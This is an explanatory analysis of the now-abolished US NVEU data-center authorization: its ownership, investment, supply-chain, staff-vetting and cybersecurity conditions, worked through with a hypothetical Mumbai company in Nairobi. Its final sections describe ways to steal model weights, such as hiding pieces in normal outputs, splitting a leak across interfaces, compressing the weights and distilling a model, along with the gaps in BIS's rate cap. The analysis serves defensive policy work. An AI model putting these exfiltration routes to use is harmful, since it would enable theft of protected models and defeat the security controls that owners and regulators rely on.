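BIS could revoke an NVEU if the holder broke the conditions or refused to cooperate with an audit. It could also do so if either government ended its arrangement, even if the company had done nothing wrong. Under paragraph 19 of Supplement No. 10, a company that committed a violation could also lose its chip allocation, be refused ordinary licenses and have its status revoked worldwide. Neither Supplement No. 9 nor Supplement No. 10 contained a notice period, a right to a hearing or a rule about chips already in the data center.

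In December 2024, six weeks before the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule removing companies from the older program. In the same rule, BIS added other organizations to its Entity List over national security and foreign policy concerns. The list names foreign organizations that face special license requirements. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) appeared alongside this rule.

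The 2025 removals are more troubling for anyone who wanted to rely on the status. BIS announced that it would remove Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese chip factories, and a plant in Dalian that Intel had sold to SK Hynix, effective 31 December. Commerce did not accuse the companies of breaking their conditions, but called the arrangement a loophole that put American firms at a disadvantage. BIS gave the companies 120 days' notice and said it intended to license what they needed to run the existing factories, but not what they needed to expand or upgrade them.

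This is only partial evidence about data centers, because the factories were in China, where US policy had been getting stricter for years and no NVEU data center could be located. But being from South Korea, a close US ally, did not protect Samsung and SK Hynix. US policy toward other countries can also change, as it did in November 2026, when BIS began to require licenses for chips going to Malaysia.

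Losing the status would probably have hurt a data center more slowly than a chip factory, because a factory needs a steady supply of parts and materials, while installed AI chips keep working. But without BIS licenses, the company could not have replaced failed chips or added more as its ceiling rose, which might have worried a lender financing a site over several years.

Any data center with the status would have lost it in November 2026, when BIS abolished the authorization. BIS still approves some buyers in advance. Holland & Knight notes that chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a license, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities.

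## Checking owners, partners, suppliers and staff

The four departments reviewing an application had to decide whether they trusted the people and firms involved with the chips. The tests are in four paragraphs of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph 13 covers owners, paragraph 2 military ties, paragraph 3 investments, business partners and equipment, and paragraph 18 staff. Most of the tests concern links to Macau and the D:5 countries, above all China. The tests on owners, military ties and investments also applied to the applicant's parent companies and subsidiaries, so the Mumbai company could have failed because of a Singapore subsidiary's deal that had nothing to do with Kenya.

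### Owners

The ownership test comes from the rules for American companies that do classified government work. Under the contractors' manual in the Code of Federal Regulations, such a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm a classified contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most of these contractors, adds in *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence* that this applies even if the foreign interest has never used the power.

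Under the manual, Canadian and Chinese owners both count as foreign. BIS could not copy that rule, because nearly every NVEU applicant would have been foreign. Paragraph 13 therefore covered only influence related to Macau or a D:5 country. A Saudi fund could have owned 30% of the Mumbai company, and a Japanese bank could have financed it, without raising a FOCI problem.

BIS kept the manual's eight factors for judging a company, but some of them fit a foreign data center better than others.

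| Factor in the manual | What it would have meant for the Mumbai company |
|---|---|
| Espionage against US targets | Spying by a Chinese shareholder, or by the Chinese government behind it |
| Enforcement actions for unauthorized technology transfer | A past penalty for reselling controlled chips |
| Compliance with US laws and contracts | Its record under US export rules |
| Sensitivity of the information it would access | Presumably chips, customer data and model weights, since there is no classified information |
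| Source, nature and extent of the foreign influence | The size of any stake from a country of concern, at every level up to the ultimate parent |
| Security and information-exchange agreements | Little, because the United States is unlikely to have one with a country of concern |
| Ownership or control by a foreign government | Chinese state ownership, for example, but not Indian state ownership |
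| Any other sign that foreign interests could control or influence it | A Chinese lender with a veto over the budget, for example |

Paragraph 13 listed five more factors, three of which largely repeat the manual. The two new ones were the company's financial viability and counterintelligence concerns about its owners and senior managers. BIS did not explain why it included financial viability, but the reason is probably that a company close to insolvency is easier to buy or to pressure through a loan.

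BIS made the test stricter in one respect. Under the manual, the factors are weighed together, and a contractor that fails can usually fix the problem. Paragraph 13 called for standards "to ensure there are no" FOCI factors related to the countries of concern. It cited the manual's list of factors but not its list of remedies.

### A listed company with Chinese shareholders

Suppose the Mumbai company is worth $10 billion and its shares trade mainly in London. Three Chinese investors own shares in it: a private insurer owns $800,000 worth, a state-owned asset manager $700,000 and a provincial government's pension fund $500,000.

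Paragraph 3 required the company to report stakes held by entities based in Macau or a D:5 country, except those under 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. One percent of this company is $100 million, so the limit was $1 million, and each stake is below it. But the company had to add together all stakes held by bodies controlled by the same country's national or local governments. The asset manager and the pension fund together hold $1.2 million, or 0.012% of the company, so the company would have had to report both stakes. The insurer's stake would have been exempt unless the insurer was affiliated with other such investors or acting in concert with them.

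The 1% figure would almost never have mattered, because it is the lower of the two only for a company worth less than $100 million, and 60,000 H100s would cost about $1.5 billion at $25,000 each.

The exemption also applied only to companies whose shares trade mainly on an exchange in a Tier 1 country. A company listed mainly in Mumbai would have had to report every Chinese entity's stake, however small. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for export-control purposes, so funds based there would count too. An honest company could easily fail to comply, because a share register often shows only the bank or broker that holds shares for its clients, not the investors themselves. Paragraph 3 also didn't specify whether to value a stake at its purchase price or its market price. At market price, a $900,000 stake would cross the threshold if the shares rose by 12%, even if nobody traded.

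Reporting a stake did not by itself disqualify the company. A shareholder with 0.012% and no board seat cannot direct the company, and BIS would almost certainly have accepted such a stake, even though paragraph 13, read literally, makes no exception for small FOCI factors.

The hard case is a bigger holder. Suppose the state-owned asset manager has 9% and can appoint a director. The manual offers an American contractor several ways out, depending on how much power the foreign owner has:

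- If the owner has no right to a board seat, the board may only need to pass a resolution that identifies the shareholder and certifies that it will have no access to classified information.
- If the owner can appoint a director but does not control the company, the two sides can sign a security control agreement. At least one outside director must then be an American citizen with a security clearance.
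- If the owner controls the company, it can keep a minority of the board under a stricter agreement, or hand its votes to cleared American citizens.

The 9% holder would fall under the middle option. Paragraph 13 did not offer that option, and it is hard to see how an Indian board would have found an American director with a clearance for a data center in Kenya. BIS could tailor conditions for national applicants, so it might have accepted something similar. Otherwise the company would have had to persuade the shareholder to sell, since a listed company normally cannot force one out. Under the manual, a contractor that discovers a problem after getting its clearance can also keep the clearance while it negotiates a remedy in good faith. An NVEU holder had no such protection if a Chinese fund bought a large stake on the open market.

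The reporting duty covered loans as well as shares. But it applied only to "entities" based in the countries of concern and to people or firms on two US blacklists, so it did not clearly cover a Chinese citizen who personally owned 5%. Paragraph 13 would probably have applied to that shareholder anyway, through its factor on counterintelligence concerns about owners.

Since the NVEU ended, BIS has shifted its focus from who owns the data center to who owns its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data center checks whether companies or people from Macau or D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control its customers.

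### Partners with military ties

Paragraph 2 required the company to have no ties to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users", and counted research agreements and joint activities as ties. It covered what employees did in their professional capacities, such as advising a Chinese military laboratory, but not their private friendships.

BIS took its definition of a military end user from another export rule. The definition includes armed forces, national police and any organization whose work is meant to support military uses. Paragraph 2 names no countries, so read literally, it would have disqualified an Indian company that ran servers for the Indian army. Companies would have had to meet the same paragraph to become universal end users, so the literal reading would also have disqualified Microsoft and Amazon, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon.

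The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can hardly have intended that. In the same rule, it narrowed one of the application's questions about military dealings to Macau and the D:5 countries, which suggests that it had only those in mind. But paragraph 9, on prohibited uses, specifies which countries' armed forces it covers, so BIS knew how to write the limit when it wanted one. An applicant with defense contracts at home would have been wise to get BIS's view in writing.

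Even on the narrow reading, a company could fail without knowing it. Suppose the Mumbai company's software subsidiary has a research agreement with a Chinese robotics firm that also supplies the Chinese army, which may not be public knowledge. Hughes Hubbard & Reed told applicants that ignorance might not protect them, because BIS had emphasized in late 2024 that it would hold companies without adequate controls responsible for evasion that had a "high probability" of occurring, as well as evasion they knew about. The law firm advised companies to build a method for spotting high-probability cases and to investigate those more closely.

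Ordinary joint work with Chinese companies was allowed, but paragraph 3 required the holder to notify the US government of all "cooperative activities" with any entity based in Macau or a D:5 country, and with anyone on the Entity List or the Treasury Department's main sanctions list. BIS set no minimum size for these activities, so besides joint ventures, even a shared stand at a trade fair might have counted, and a large company would have had trouble compiling a complete list.

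### American investment limits for an Indian company

Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury Department has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Under these rules, known as part 850 after their place in the federal regulations, investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited, allowed with a notice to Treasury, or not covered, according to Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Treasury does not review deals case by case and has no plans to publish a list of these companies.

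Akin's *Treasury Proposes To Significantly Expand Prohibitions On US Outbound Investment* (2026) lists the deals that part 850 covers: buying a stake in a covered Chinese company, lending to it on terms that can turn into ownership, forming a joint venture, building a new business in China, and joining a foreign fund that is likely to invest there. Part 850 does not cover technology licensing, consulting or purchasing contracts. According to a table by the law firm Pillsbury, an AI deal is prohibited if the Chinese company develops a system trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. It is also prohibited, whatever the amount of computing, if the system is meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use.

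Part 850 applies to Americans, but paragraph 3 required every validated end user to follow it as if the user were American, along with the user's parents, its subsidiaries and their staff in their professional capacities. Suppose the Mumbai company's venture fund in Singapore buys 5% of a private AI startup in Shenzhen that has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. If no American is involved, the purchase breaks no US investment rule, but it would have broken paragraph 3. The fund could have bought shares in a Chinese AI company on a stock exchange, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted transaction* exempts publicly traded securities as long as the investor gets no more than the usual rights of a minority shareholder.

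Treasury can exempt deals involving people from a country that addresses the same security risks through its own measures. *Factors Related to a Designation Under 31 CFR § 850.501(g)* (Treasury Department, 2025), published four days after the diffusion rule took effect, gives the criteria. Under paragraph 3, BIS did not allow this exemption, so the Mumbai company would have had to follow the American investment controls even if India had passed its own and Treasury had recognized them.

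A company would have sent its notices to BIS, not Treasury. Under paragraph 3, companies were to file them with the NVEU application. The paragraph had no instructions for deals made after approval, although companies still had to follow part 850.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed described applicants as "effectively voluntarily subjecting themselves to U.S. extraterritorial jurisdiction", but others affected had less choice, such as a partner in a joint venture that the applicant now had to leave. The firm expected that companies would have to reconsider their ties to China and other embargoed countries, and "in many instances abandon" them, at least in AI. Cutting these ties could also put an applicant's subsidiary or assets in China at legal risk, because China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets Chinese companies sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them.

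The commitment could also have grown. Akin reports that in October 2026 Treasury proposed banning investment in most Chinese AI companies, including many that build products on someone else's model, and adding more countries of concern. BIS had incorporated part 850 by reference instead of copying its limits, so foreign holders would have had to follow any change Treasury made to that part. But Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) notes that the proposal would move the rules to a new part 851, which paragraph 3 does not mention, so BIS would have had to update that paragraph.

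Small deals can also cause trouble. According to Dechert, Treasury's first penalty under part 850 was $200,000 for failing to report a fund's AI investment of roughly $92,000. An NVEU holder that made the same mistake would have risked its authorization and therefore its supply of chips.

### Chinese chips and network equipment

Paragraph 3 required the applicant to demonstrate that it had eliminated "supply chain dependencies" on several kinds of equipment:

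- AI chips powerful enough to fall under US export controls, made by companies with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.
- Networking equipment from the same companies in four export-control categories, which include high-speed links between computers, telecommunications gear and devices that encrypt traffic.
- Anything on the "covered list" of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator. In January 2025 it included telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua cameras when used for purposes such as guarding critical infrastructure, and software from the Russian firm Kaspersky.

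The company also had to obey any bans issued under a Commerce Department program on foreign information and communications technology. In 2024, for example, Commerce barred Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. An NVEU holder with a data center in Nairobi would have had to act as though that ban applied there.

Chips and networking gear were judged by where their maker was headquartered, regardless of where they were made. A switch that an American company assembled in China would pass, but a Huawei switch assembled in Europe would fail. Chinese chips below the control threshold were also allowed.

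BIS did not define a dependency. A cluster of Huawei chips is certainly one and a single Huawei switch in a storeroom probably is not, but a real applicant would soon have faced less clear cases. The Mumbai company rents its hall from a Nairobi landlord who may have Hikvision cameras at the gate. The site also needs an outside network connection, and the local phone company may run Huawei equipment that no customer can remove. The only workable reading limits the test to equipment that the company and its contractors buy and use at the site. But the text refers to the validated end user and does not mention a site, so BIS could also have asked about the Mumbai company's offices in India.

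Other brands sell cameras made by Hikvision and Dahua under their own names, so the owner could not have proved that such equipment was absent by checking labels alone. The owner would have needed an inventory of hardware by original manufacturer, including the landlord's hardware, and would have had to update it as the FCC added to its list.

The part about AI chips overlaps with later US policy. On the day Commerce announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* (2025) describes the guidance as a warning about the risks of using them. Snyder's *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) goes further, stating that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls. On either account, a data center that installs Ascend chips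 takes a legal risk even if it has made no promises to BIS.

### Who could enter the data center alone

Paragraph 18, which had a 2026 compliance date, called for the company to provide a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. It set specific criteria only for people who could enter without an escort.

| A person's history | Unescorted access |
|---|---|
| Named on a US Treasury sanctions list | No |
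| Worked for a government, intelligence service or military based in Macau or a D:5 country | No |
| Worked for anyone on the Entity List or a US sanctions list | No |
| Worked for any other company based in Macau or a D:5 country | Only after extra vetting |
| Chinese citizen with none of these in their past | No extra check required |

The extra vetting had to cover continuing ties, relationships, obligations and anything else that might lead the person to act for an organization from one of those countries. An engineer who had worked for Lenovo could have entered the hall alone if the company doing the vetting was satisfied with the answers, but one who had worked for Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in 2019, could not.

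BIS set no time limit on the exclusion and did not define "government". A woman who taught at a state school in Shanghai for a year in the 1990s is in the excluded group if her job counts as government employment. The exclusion also covered D:5 countries other than China, including Somalia and South Sudan, which border Kenya. A guard in Nairobi who had once been a clerk in a Somali ministry could not have patrolled the building alone.

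The exclusion did not prevent the company from employing these people. They could still enter with an escort, which is practical for a visiting repair technician but not for someone who works there every night. On its plain wording, the list of exclusions also seems not to have covered remote staff, although the general vetting plan had to. An administrator who controls the machines from another city never needs physical access and is potentially more dangerous than a cleaner.

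The check would most likely have failed because applicants can lie about their past. A company can compare names with the public sanctions lists, but it learns about past jobs mostly from the applicant, and someone sent by an intelligence service would not list that connection on a résumé. The company could call former employers and check diplomas, but it has no access to police or intelligence files.

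BIS therefore also required a program to detect, assess, disclose and manage threats from insiders, people who misuse access they already have. The program had to follow the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and pay particular attention to insiders who could give others access or enable prohibited uses. Such insiders would include a technician who lets a stranger into the data hall, or a sales manager who knowingly rents chips to a front company. The guide is general advice for organizations of all kinds and doesn't define a passing standard, so BIS would have found it harder to judge whether a program was good than to tell whether a company had one.

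### How this compares with a US background investigation

A US federal employee or contractor who needs a security clearance fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Government investigators then check records and may interview people who know the applicant. Officials weigh the findings to decide whether to grant the clearance.

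BIS did not require anything like this for NVEU staff, and the US government would have struggled to do it for thousands of workers in other countries. The checks named in paragraph 18 do not cover debt or crime, both of which can make a person easier to bribe. Someone with a theft conviction, large gambling debts and no foreign employers would have passed them, though the company might have caught the problem under its own plan.

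Paragraph 18 was stricter than the clearance process on past employment, however. The clearance process does not automatically disqualify someone for life for having worked for a foreign government. An older version of its foreign influence rules, *Guideline B* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists points in an applicant's favor, such as casual and infrequent contact with foreign citizens or foreign financial interests too small to matter. Paragraph 18 had no comparable list. Without one, a personnel manager in Nairobi would have had to decide whether a former Lenovo employee's cousin in Beijing was a reason to refuse.

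### Conflicts with local employment and privacy law

Kenya's Employment Act forbids employers to discriminate, directly or indirectly, on grounds that include nationality and ethnic or social origin. BIS avoided the most obvious conflict by asking about past employers instead of nationality. The rule would have excluded a Kenyan who had worked for the Chinese embassy but not a Chinese citizen who had worked only for Kenyan firms. But most former employees of the Somali government are Somali, so a rejected guard could argue that the rule discriminated indirectly. The employer's best defense would be that the Act permits distinctions based on an inherent requirement of the job. A Kenyan court would have to decide whether a condition set by a foreign regulator counts as such a requirement.

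The extra vetting creates a bigger problem under privacy law. Kenya's Data Protection Act treats family details as sensitive personal data, and asking about someone's continuing ties and relationships will bring up such details. The company had to keep its compliance records for five years and show them to BIS on request, but the Act requires the person's consent and suitable safeguards for sending sensitive data abroad. If an employee refused consent, the company could have been unable to answer BIS without breaking Kenyan law.

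The same problem could arise in Europe, and for companies that never applied for an NVEU. BIS also made paragraph 18 a condition of the license exception under which an American developer could store controlled model weights at its own site in a Tier 2 country such as Poland. Polish labor law lets an employer demand only a short list of information from a job applicant, which includes relevant past jobs but not relatives abroad. An employer may ask for more, but needs the applicant's consent and cannot penalize a refusal.

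European data protection law also lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU or national law. A condition in US export regulations does not qualify. The company would have to rely on its legitimate interests instead and show that they outweigh the employee's. It could probably do so for a sanctions check or a question about past employers. Collecting details about a person's family for a file that a foreign government can inspect would be much harder to justify.

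BIS made a local-law exception for customer lists, but paragraph 18 has none. A company that could not lawfully vet someone would therefore have had to keep that person under escort or ask BIS to accept a different check.

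## Cybersecurity: FedRAMP High and the added controls

The two computer security conditions had a compliance date in January 2026, as did the staff vetting condition. Paragraph 14 of Supplement No. 10 required every data center to match FedRAMP High, the top level in the program through which the US government vets commercial cloud services for its agencies. The company also had to add nine measures and have an outside auditor confirm all of this once a year. Paragraph 15 added rules specific to AI, including a limit on how fast data could leave a system that held a controlled model. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted the most advanced American models stored abroad "only under stringent security conditions", and these two paragraphs contain most of those conditions.

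### How the standards fit together

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, maintains NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security measures for federal information systems. Each measure is called a "control" and has a code. AC-3, in the Access Control family, requires a system to enforce its own rules about who may do what. Many controls have numbered enhancements, such as AC-3(7), which adds to AC-3. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference* gives a total of 1,014 active controls and enhancements in 20 families.

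Nobody applies all 1,014 controls. A federal agency first rates its information under a standard called FIPS 199. It rates as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow if the information leaked (confidentiality), if somebody altered it (integrity) and if nobody could reach it (availability). High means severe or catastrophic harm. A second standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* then assigns each rating a starting set of controls, called a baseline.

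The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies this method to the commercial cloud services that federal agencies use. It trimmed its own versions of the baselines by scoring each control against a public list of hacking techniques. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *FedRAMP Revision 5 Explained*, the Low baseline has 156 controls, Moderate 323 and High 410, or about 40% of the control catalogue. Schellman, a firm that audits cloud services, describes High as the choice for systems whose compromise would be catastrophic for the agencies using them.

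Much of the catalogue is deliberately incomplete. A typical control requires a review at an "organization-defined frequency", which someone then has to specify. For years FedRAMP specified many of these values itself, so "FedRAMP High" meant a list of controls plus a set of minimum values.

### What paragraph 14 required

Paragraph 14, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, required data centers to comply with NIST 800-53, "consistent with the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High". It did not require a FedRAMP authorization, which the Mumbai company could hardly have obtained. Cloud services have traditionally needed a federal agency to sponsor them, and a data center in Kenya with Indian and Kenyan customers has no agency to do so.

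BIS replaced the agency with a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), a private firm that FedRAMP accredits to audit cloud services. The 3PAO had to attest every year that the data center complied, and the company had to make the attestation available to BIS. The 3PAO also had to have completed a High-level certification for at least one cloud provider.

Under FedRAMP, an agency official reviews the audit and accepts the remaining risk before the agency uses the service. Paragraph 14 required no such review after the company received its NVEU, and no official had to read the attestation unless BIS asked for it. The company also chose and paid its own auditor.

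The words "consistent with" were useful because parts of the High baseline make no sense for a data center in Nairobi. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* includes AC-8, which requires a log-in notice telling users they are entering a US government system. That notice would have been false on the Mumbai company's machines. PS-3(3), also in High, requires some staff to show that they need access for official government duties. An assessor would presumably have marked such controls as not applicable, but paragraph 14 had no procedure for exceptions.

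Compliance had to be "certified as appropriate for compliance with these conditions", but BIS did not name the certifier in that sentence. It was most likely the 3PAO. The paragraph also did not specify an edition of NIST 800-53. Coalfire's *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, published by a 3PAO that was offering to do the audits, interpreted the reference as Revision 5. That must be right, since the security operations center control, IR-4(14), first appeared in that edition.

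Paragraph 14 also required advanced model weights and "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" to be rated high under FIPS 199 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. One high rating is enough to put a system in the High baseline, so the other two formally changed little. The availability rating is odd because an owner whose weights are stolen still has them, but it fits High's requirements for keeping systems running, such as an alternate power supply for long outages.

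Including training techniques meant that the only safe course was to treat all customer storage as high-impact, because the owner of a data center cannot tell which customer files contain them. A weights file is large and easy to recognize, but a training technique may be a few lines in a customer's code.

### The nine added controls

The table lists what each of the nine controls requires and whether FedRAMP High already includes that requirement. Supplement No. 10 gives no reasons for choosing these controls, so the last column is inferred.

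| Control | Requirement | Already in High? | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7) | Grant access through defined roles | No | An auditor can see from a short list of roles who can reach weights or control systems |
| AT-2(1) | Simulate attacks as part of staff training | No | Intruders often begin by deceiving an employee |
| CA-8(3) | Have testers try to get past the building's entry controls | No | Chips are valuable and portable |
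| CM-7(4) | List forbidden programs and block them | No, but High has a stricter alternative | Unclear |
| CM-11(2) | Let only users with explicit privileged status install software | No | A stolen ordinary account cannot be used to install spying tools |
| IR-4(14) | Run a security operations center | No | Somebody has to notice a slow theft |
| PE-3(3) | Post guards at chosen entrances day and night | No | Burglary and diversion of chips |
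| PM-3 | Include security in investment planning | No | A company might cut its security budget after approval |
| PS-7 | Hold contractors to the company's personnel security rules | Yes, and in Low and Moderate | Foreign sites often rely on local contractors |

Eight of the nine added controls are outside the FedRAMP High baseline, so the working total was 418. FedRAMP's markings date from 2026, but its Revision 5 baselines were already in use when BIS wrote the rule.

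**Access and training.** Some of the added controls only tighten what High already contains. Under FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)*, High already requires a company to manage administrators' accounts either by role or by attributes such as department or location. AC-3(7) removes that choice and requires roles for all users. If the Mumbai company makes "night technician" a role, it can grant a new technician the right permissions in one step and remove them the same way when she leaves. High also includes training on how to recognize deception, according to FedRAMP's *Awareness and Training (AT)*, and AT-2(1) adds simulated attacks. One example, from an older NIST text on STIG Viewer, is an unannounced attempt to coax information out of employees.

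FedRAMP High requires independent hackers to attack the computer systems and a "red team" to imitate a real adversary. FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* does not place CA-8(3), which tests physical access to the facility, in any baseline. Under that control, the Mumbai company would have hired people to try to slip in behind an employee or talk their way past the gate. NIST lets the organization decide how often to run these tests and whether to warn the guards. A company could have complied with one announced attempt every few years and learned very little from it.

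PE-3(3), in FedRAMP's *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, requires guards at entrances around the clock. Staffing one post for 168 hours a week takes 3.5 people working 48 hours each, before holidays and illness, so a site with two entrances needs at least seven. IR-4(14) requires a security operations center, a team that monitors alerts from across a company's systems and responds to them. NIST sets no staffing hours for the center, and FedRAMP's *Incident Response* adds nothing to the control. FedRAMP High already requires an incident response team that can be sent to any location the organization specifies, so the center mainly adds monitoring.

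CM-7(4) is the strangest of the added controls. It requires an "allow-all, deny-by-exception" policy, in which every program runs unless it is on a list of forbidden ones. FedRAMP High already includes CM-7(5), which blocks every program that is not on an approved list. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* lists the two controls side by side, but a machine cannot have both policies as its default. Tenable's *Unauthorized Software / Blacklisting* reproduces earlier NIST guidance under which the approved list is the stronger policy and an organization may use it in place of the forbidden list, so a sensible assessor would have accepted that substitution.

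BIS may have picked the wrong number. It may also have chosen it deliberately, because cloud customers run their own programs on rented machines, and the provider cannot approve each program in advance but can block known malware. A company might then have used the list of approved programs for its own control systems and the list of forbidden programs for customers' machines.

PM-3, written for federal agencies, requires an organization to include the cost of its security program in its capital planning. CSF Tools' *Program Management* places it only in NIST's separate privacy baseline. It would have let an assessor ask the Mumbai company for its security budget. PS-7, on contractor personnel, adds no new requirement because every FedRAMP baseline already has it, but it is among the most important controls on the list for a company that rents a hall from one firm and hires guards from another.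 FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* shows that contractors must follow the company's personnel rules and report when a worker with a badge or system privileges leaves. PS-7 would have been the natural way to apply the vetting rules in paragraph 18 to the Nairobi guards.

The Defense Department had already used the method of adding a short list of controls to FedRAMP High. According to Microsoft, the department requires High plus ten further controls for cloud services at its Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive unclassified work. InfusionPoints' *DISA Releases Rev 5 Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* reports that the list later grew to 13. The department was one of the four agencies on the committee that would have reviewed NVEU applications, so BIS's drafters probably knew the approach. The contents of the two lists are harder to connect. *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*,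 from myctrl.tools' unofficial catalogue, marks CA-8(3) as applying at Levels 5 and 6 but not at Level 4. Supplement No. 10 does not mention the department's cloud rules.

Several controls that BIS left out, none of them in FedRAMP High, look more relevant to the theft of chips and model weights than some of those it chose. PE-3(2) covers security checks at the perimeter for people carrying out equipment or information. CM-8(8) covers automatic tracking of equipment by location. AC-3(2) requires two people to approve a sensitive action, which would stop a single administrator from copying a model. BIS dealt with location separately, through the applicant's plan for proving that the chips had not left the country, and with tampering in another part of paragraph 14, but it had no substitute for the two-person rule.

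### Paragraph 15: guidance that became compulsory

Paragraph 15 began with a document written as advice. In April 2024 the National Security Agency (NSA), with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries, published "Deploying AI Systems Securely". It is meant for organizations that run AI systems somebody else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud. Its recommendations include:

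- dividing the network into zones and hardening the machines that run the model
- checking that model files are genuine before use
- securing the interfaces through which users and programs reach the model
- keeping weights in isolated storage
- logging activity and testing the system from outside

BIS required compliance with "all best practices" in the sheet. The sheet also refers to some of CISA's performance goals, a voluntary list of basic protections, such as separating networks and using phishing-resistant log-ins, for organizations of all kinds. The company had to carry out CISA's recommended actions for every goal the sheet mentions. BIS named version 1.0 of the goals, so a later edition would not have applied until BIS changed the paragraph.

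Most of this overlaps with FedRAMP High, and a company that had passed the audit would have done much of it already. The harder problem was deciding who had to do the rest. The NSA wrote for an organization that runs a model, but the Mumbai company might only rent out chips, with a customer choosing the model, loading it and opening it to users. Under paragraph 15, the validated company had to "establish and bear responsibility" for the practices. It could have written the NSA's recommendations into its customer contracts, but it would have had little ability to check whether customers followed them in their own software.

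The logging requirement raises the same difficulty. The company had to keep records of usage, including the use of outside companies' programming interfaces (APIs) and of tools for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A provider can record who rented which machines, for how long and how much data moved. But if a customer fine-tunes a model with its own code, the provider may see only that the chips were busy. The requirement makes most sense for APIs and fine-tuning services that the provider itself offers. BIS did not specify how detailed the records had to be, so a company that logged only rentals could have claimed to comply.

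### Keeping controlled weights apart

The strictest rules in paragraph 15 applied only to controlled model weights, meaning the weights of unpublished models at or above the computing threshold. Outside Tier 1, these weights could be stored only at facilities that a company based in Tier 1 owned or operated. The rules would therefore have mattered to the Norwegian firm with a data center in Brazil, but seldom to the Mumbai company.

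That firm would have had to keep the weights on "dedicated devices" that no other organization used or kept data on. Clouds normally spread many customers' files over shared storage. Dedicated storage for one model is cheap, since a trillion-parameter model takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single drive.

The cost of compliance depends on whether a running model counts as stored, since its weights must be in the chips' memory to answer requests. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips, and a busy service runs many copies. If weights in memory counted as stored, every server running the model would have had to be off limits to other customers. Otherwise, the firm could have switched servers between customers during the day. Counting memory as storage is safer, because an attacker who shares a server with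 the model may be able to read the model's memory.

### The six-month extraction test

BIS also required the company to limit how fast data could leave. The company had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the output rate each one needed for its legitimate purpose, and then monitor the output and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let somebody extract the weights in six months or less, the interface could give access only through a "narrow, well-defined API", such as one that answers questions or runs fine-tuning jobs.

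The threshold rate is the size of the weights divided by the number of seconds in six months. Half of a 365-day year is 182.5 days, or 15,768,000 seconds. For a one-terabyte model, that gives

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 63,400 bytes per second,

or about 63 kilobytes a second. A 250-gigabyte model has a threshold a quarter as high, about 16 kilobytes a second, so smaller models need tighter limits.

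| Connection to a one-terabyte model | Output rate | Time for one terabyte to leave | Access allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only administrator session | 1 KB/s | About 32 years | General-purpose |
| Six-month threshold | 63 KB/s | 182.5 days | Narrow API only |
| Question-answering service with 1,000 active users | 200 KB/s | 58 days | Narrow API only |
| 10-gigabit network link | 1.25 GB/s | 13 minutes | Narrow API only |

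The third row assumes that each user receives 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token, so a service crosses the threshold with fewer than 320 active users. Almost any commercial service would have exceeded it but could have continued, because it is already a narrow API. The test was meant for other routes, such as file transfers, backups and engineers' remote log-ins. An engineer with a full remote desktop could easily draw more than 63 kilobytes a second, and the firm would have had to slow that connection or replace it with a tool that performs only specific tasks.

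An attacker who has taken over the server can slowly steal the weights by hiding pieces of them in normal-looking answers, even if the service never offers the weights for download. The cap on total output makes such a theft take months, which gives the people monitoring the system more time to notice.

One gap in the test is that it applies to "every interface" separately. Ten interfaces, each limited to 60 kilobytes a second, would all pass because each would need 193 days to leak a terabyte. An attacker using all ten would need 19 days. BIS could have avoided this by capping the total data leaving the building.

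Compression also affects the six-month threshold. Engineers often store weights with fewer bits per number to make a model cheaper to run, and the compressed copy usually performs almost as well. If an attacker halves the size of a one-terabyte model before sending it, the threshold falls to about 32 kilobytes a second. BIS did not specify whether to use the original size or the smallest useful one.

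A rate cap also does little against copying by imitation, in which an attacker asks a model many questions and trains a new model on the answers without ever taking the weights. A billion tokens of answers is about four gigabytes, which takes 17.5 hours to transfer at the threshold rate. The company had to review and secure the API against "model extraction attacks", which can include this one, but the six-month calculation was designed for theft of files.

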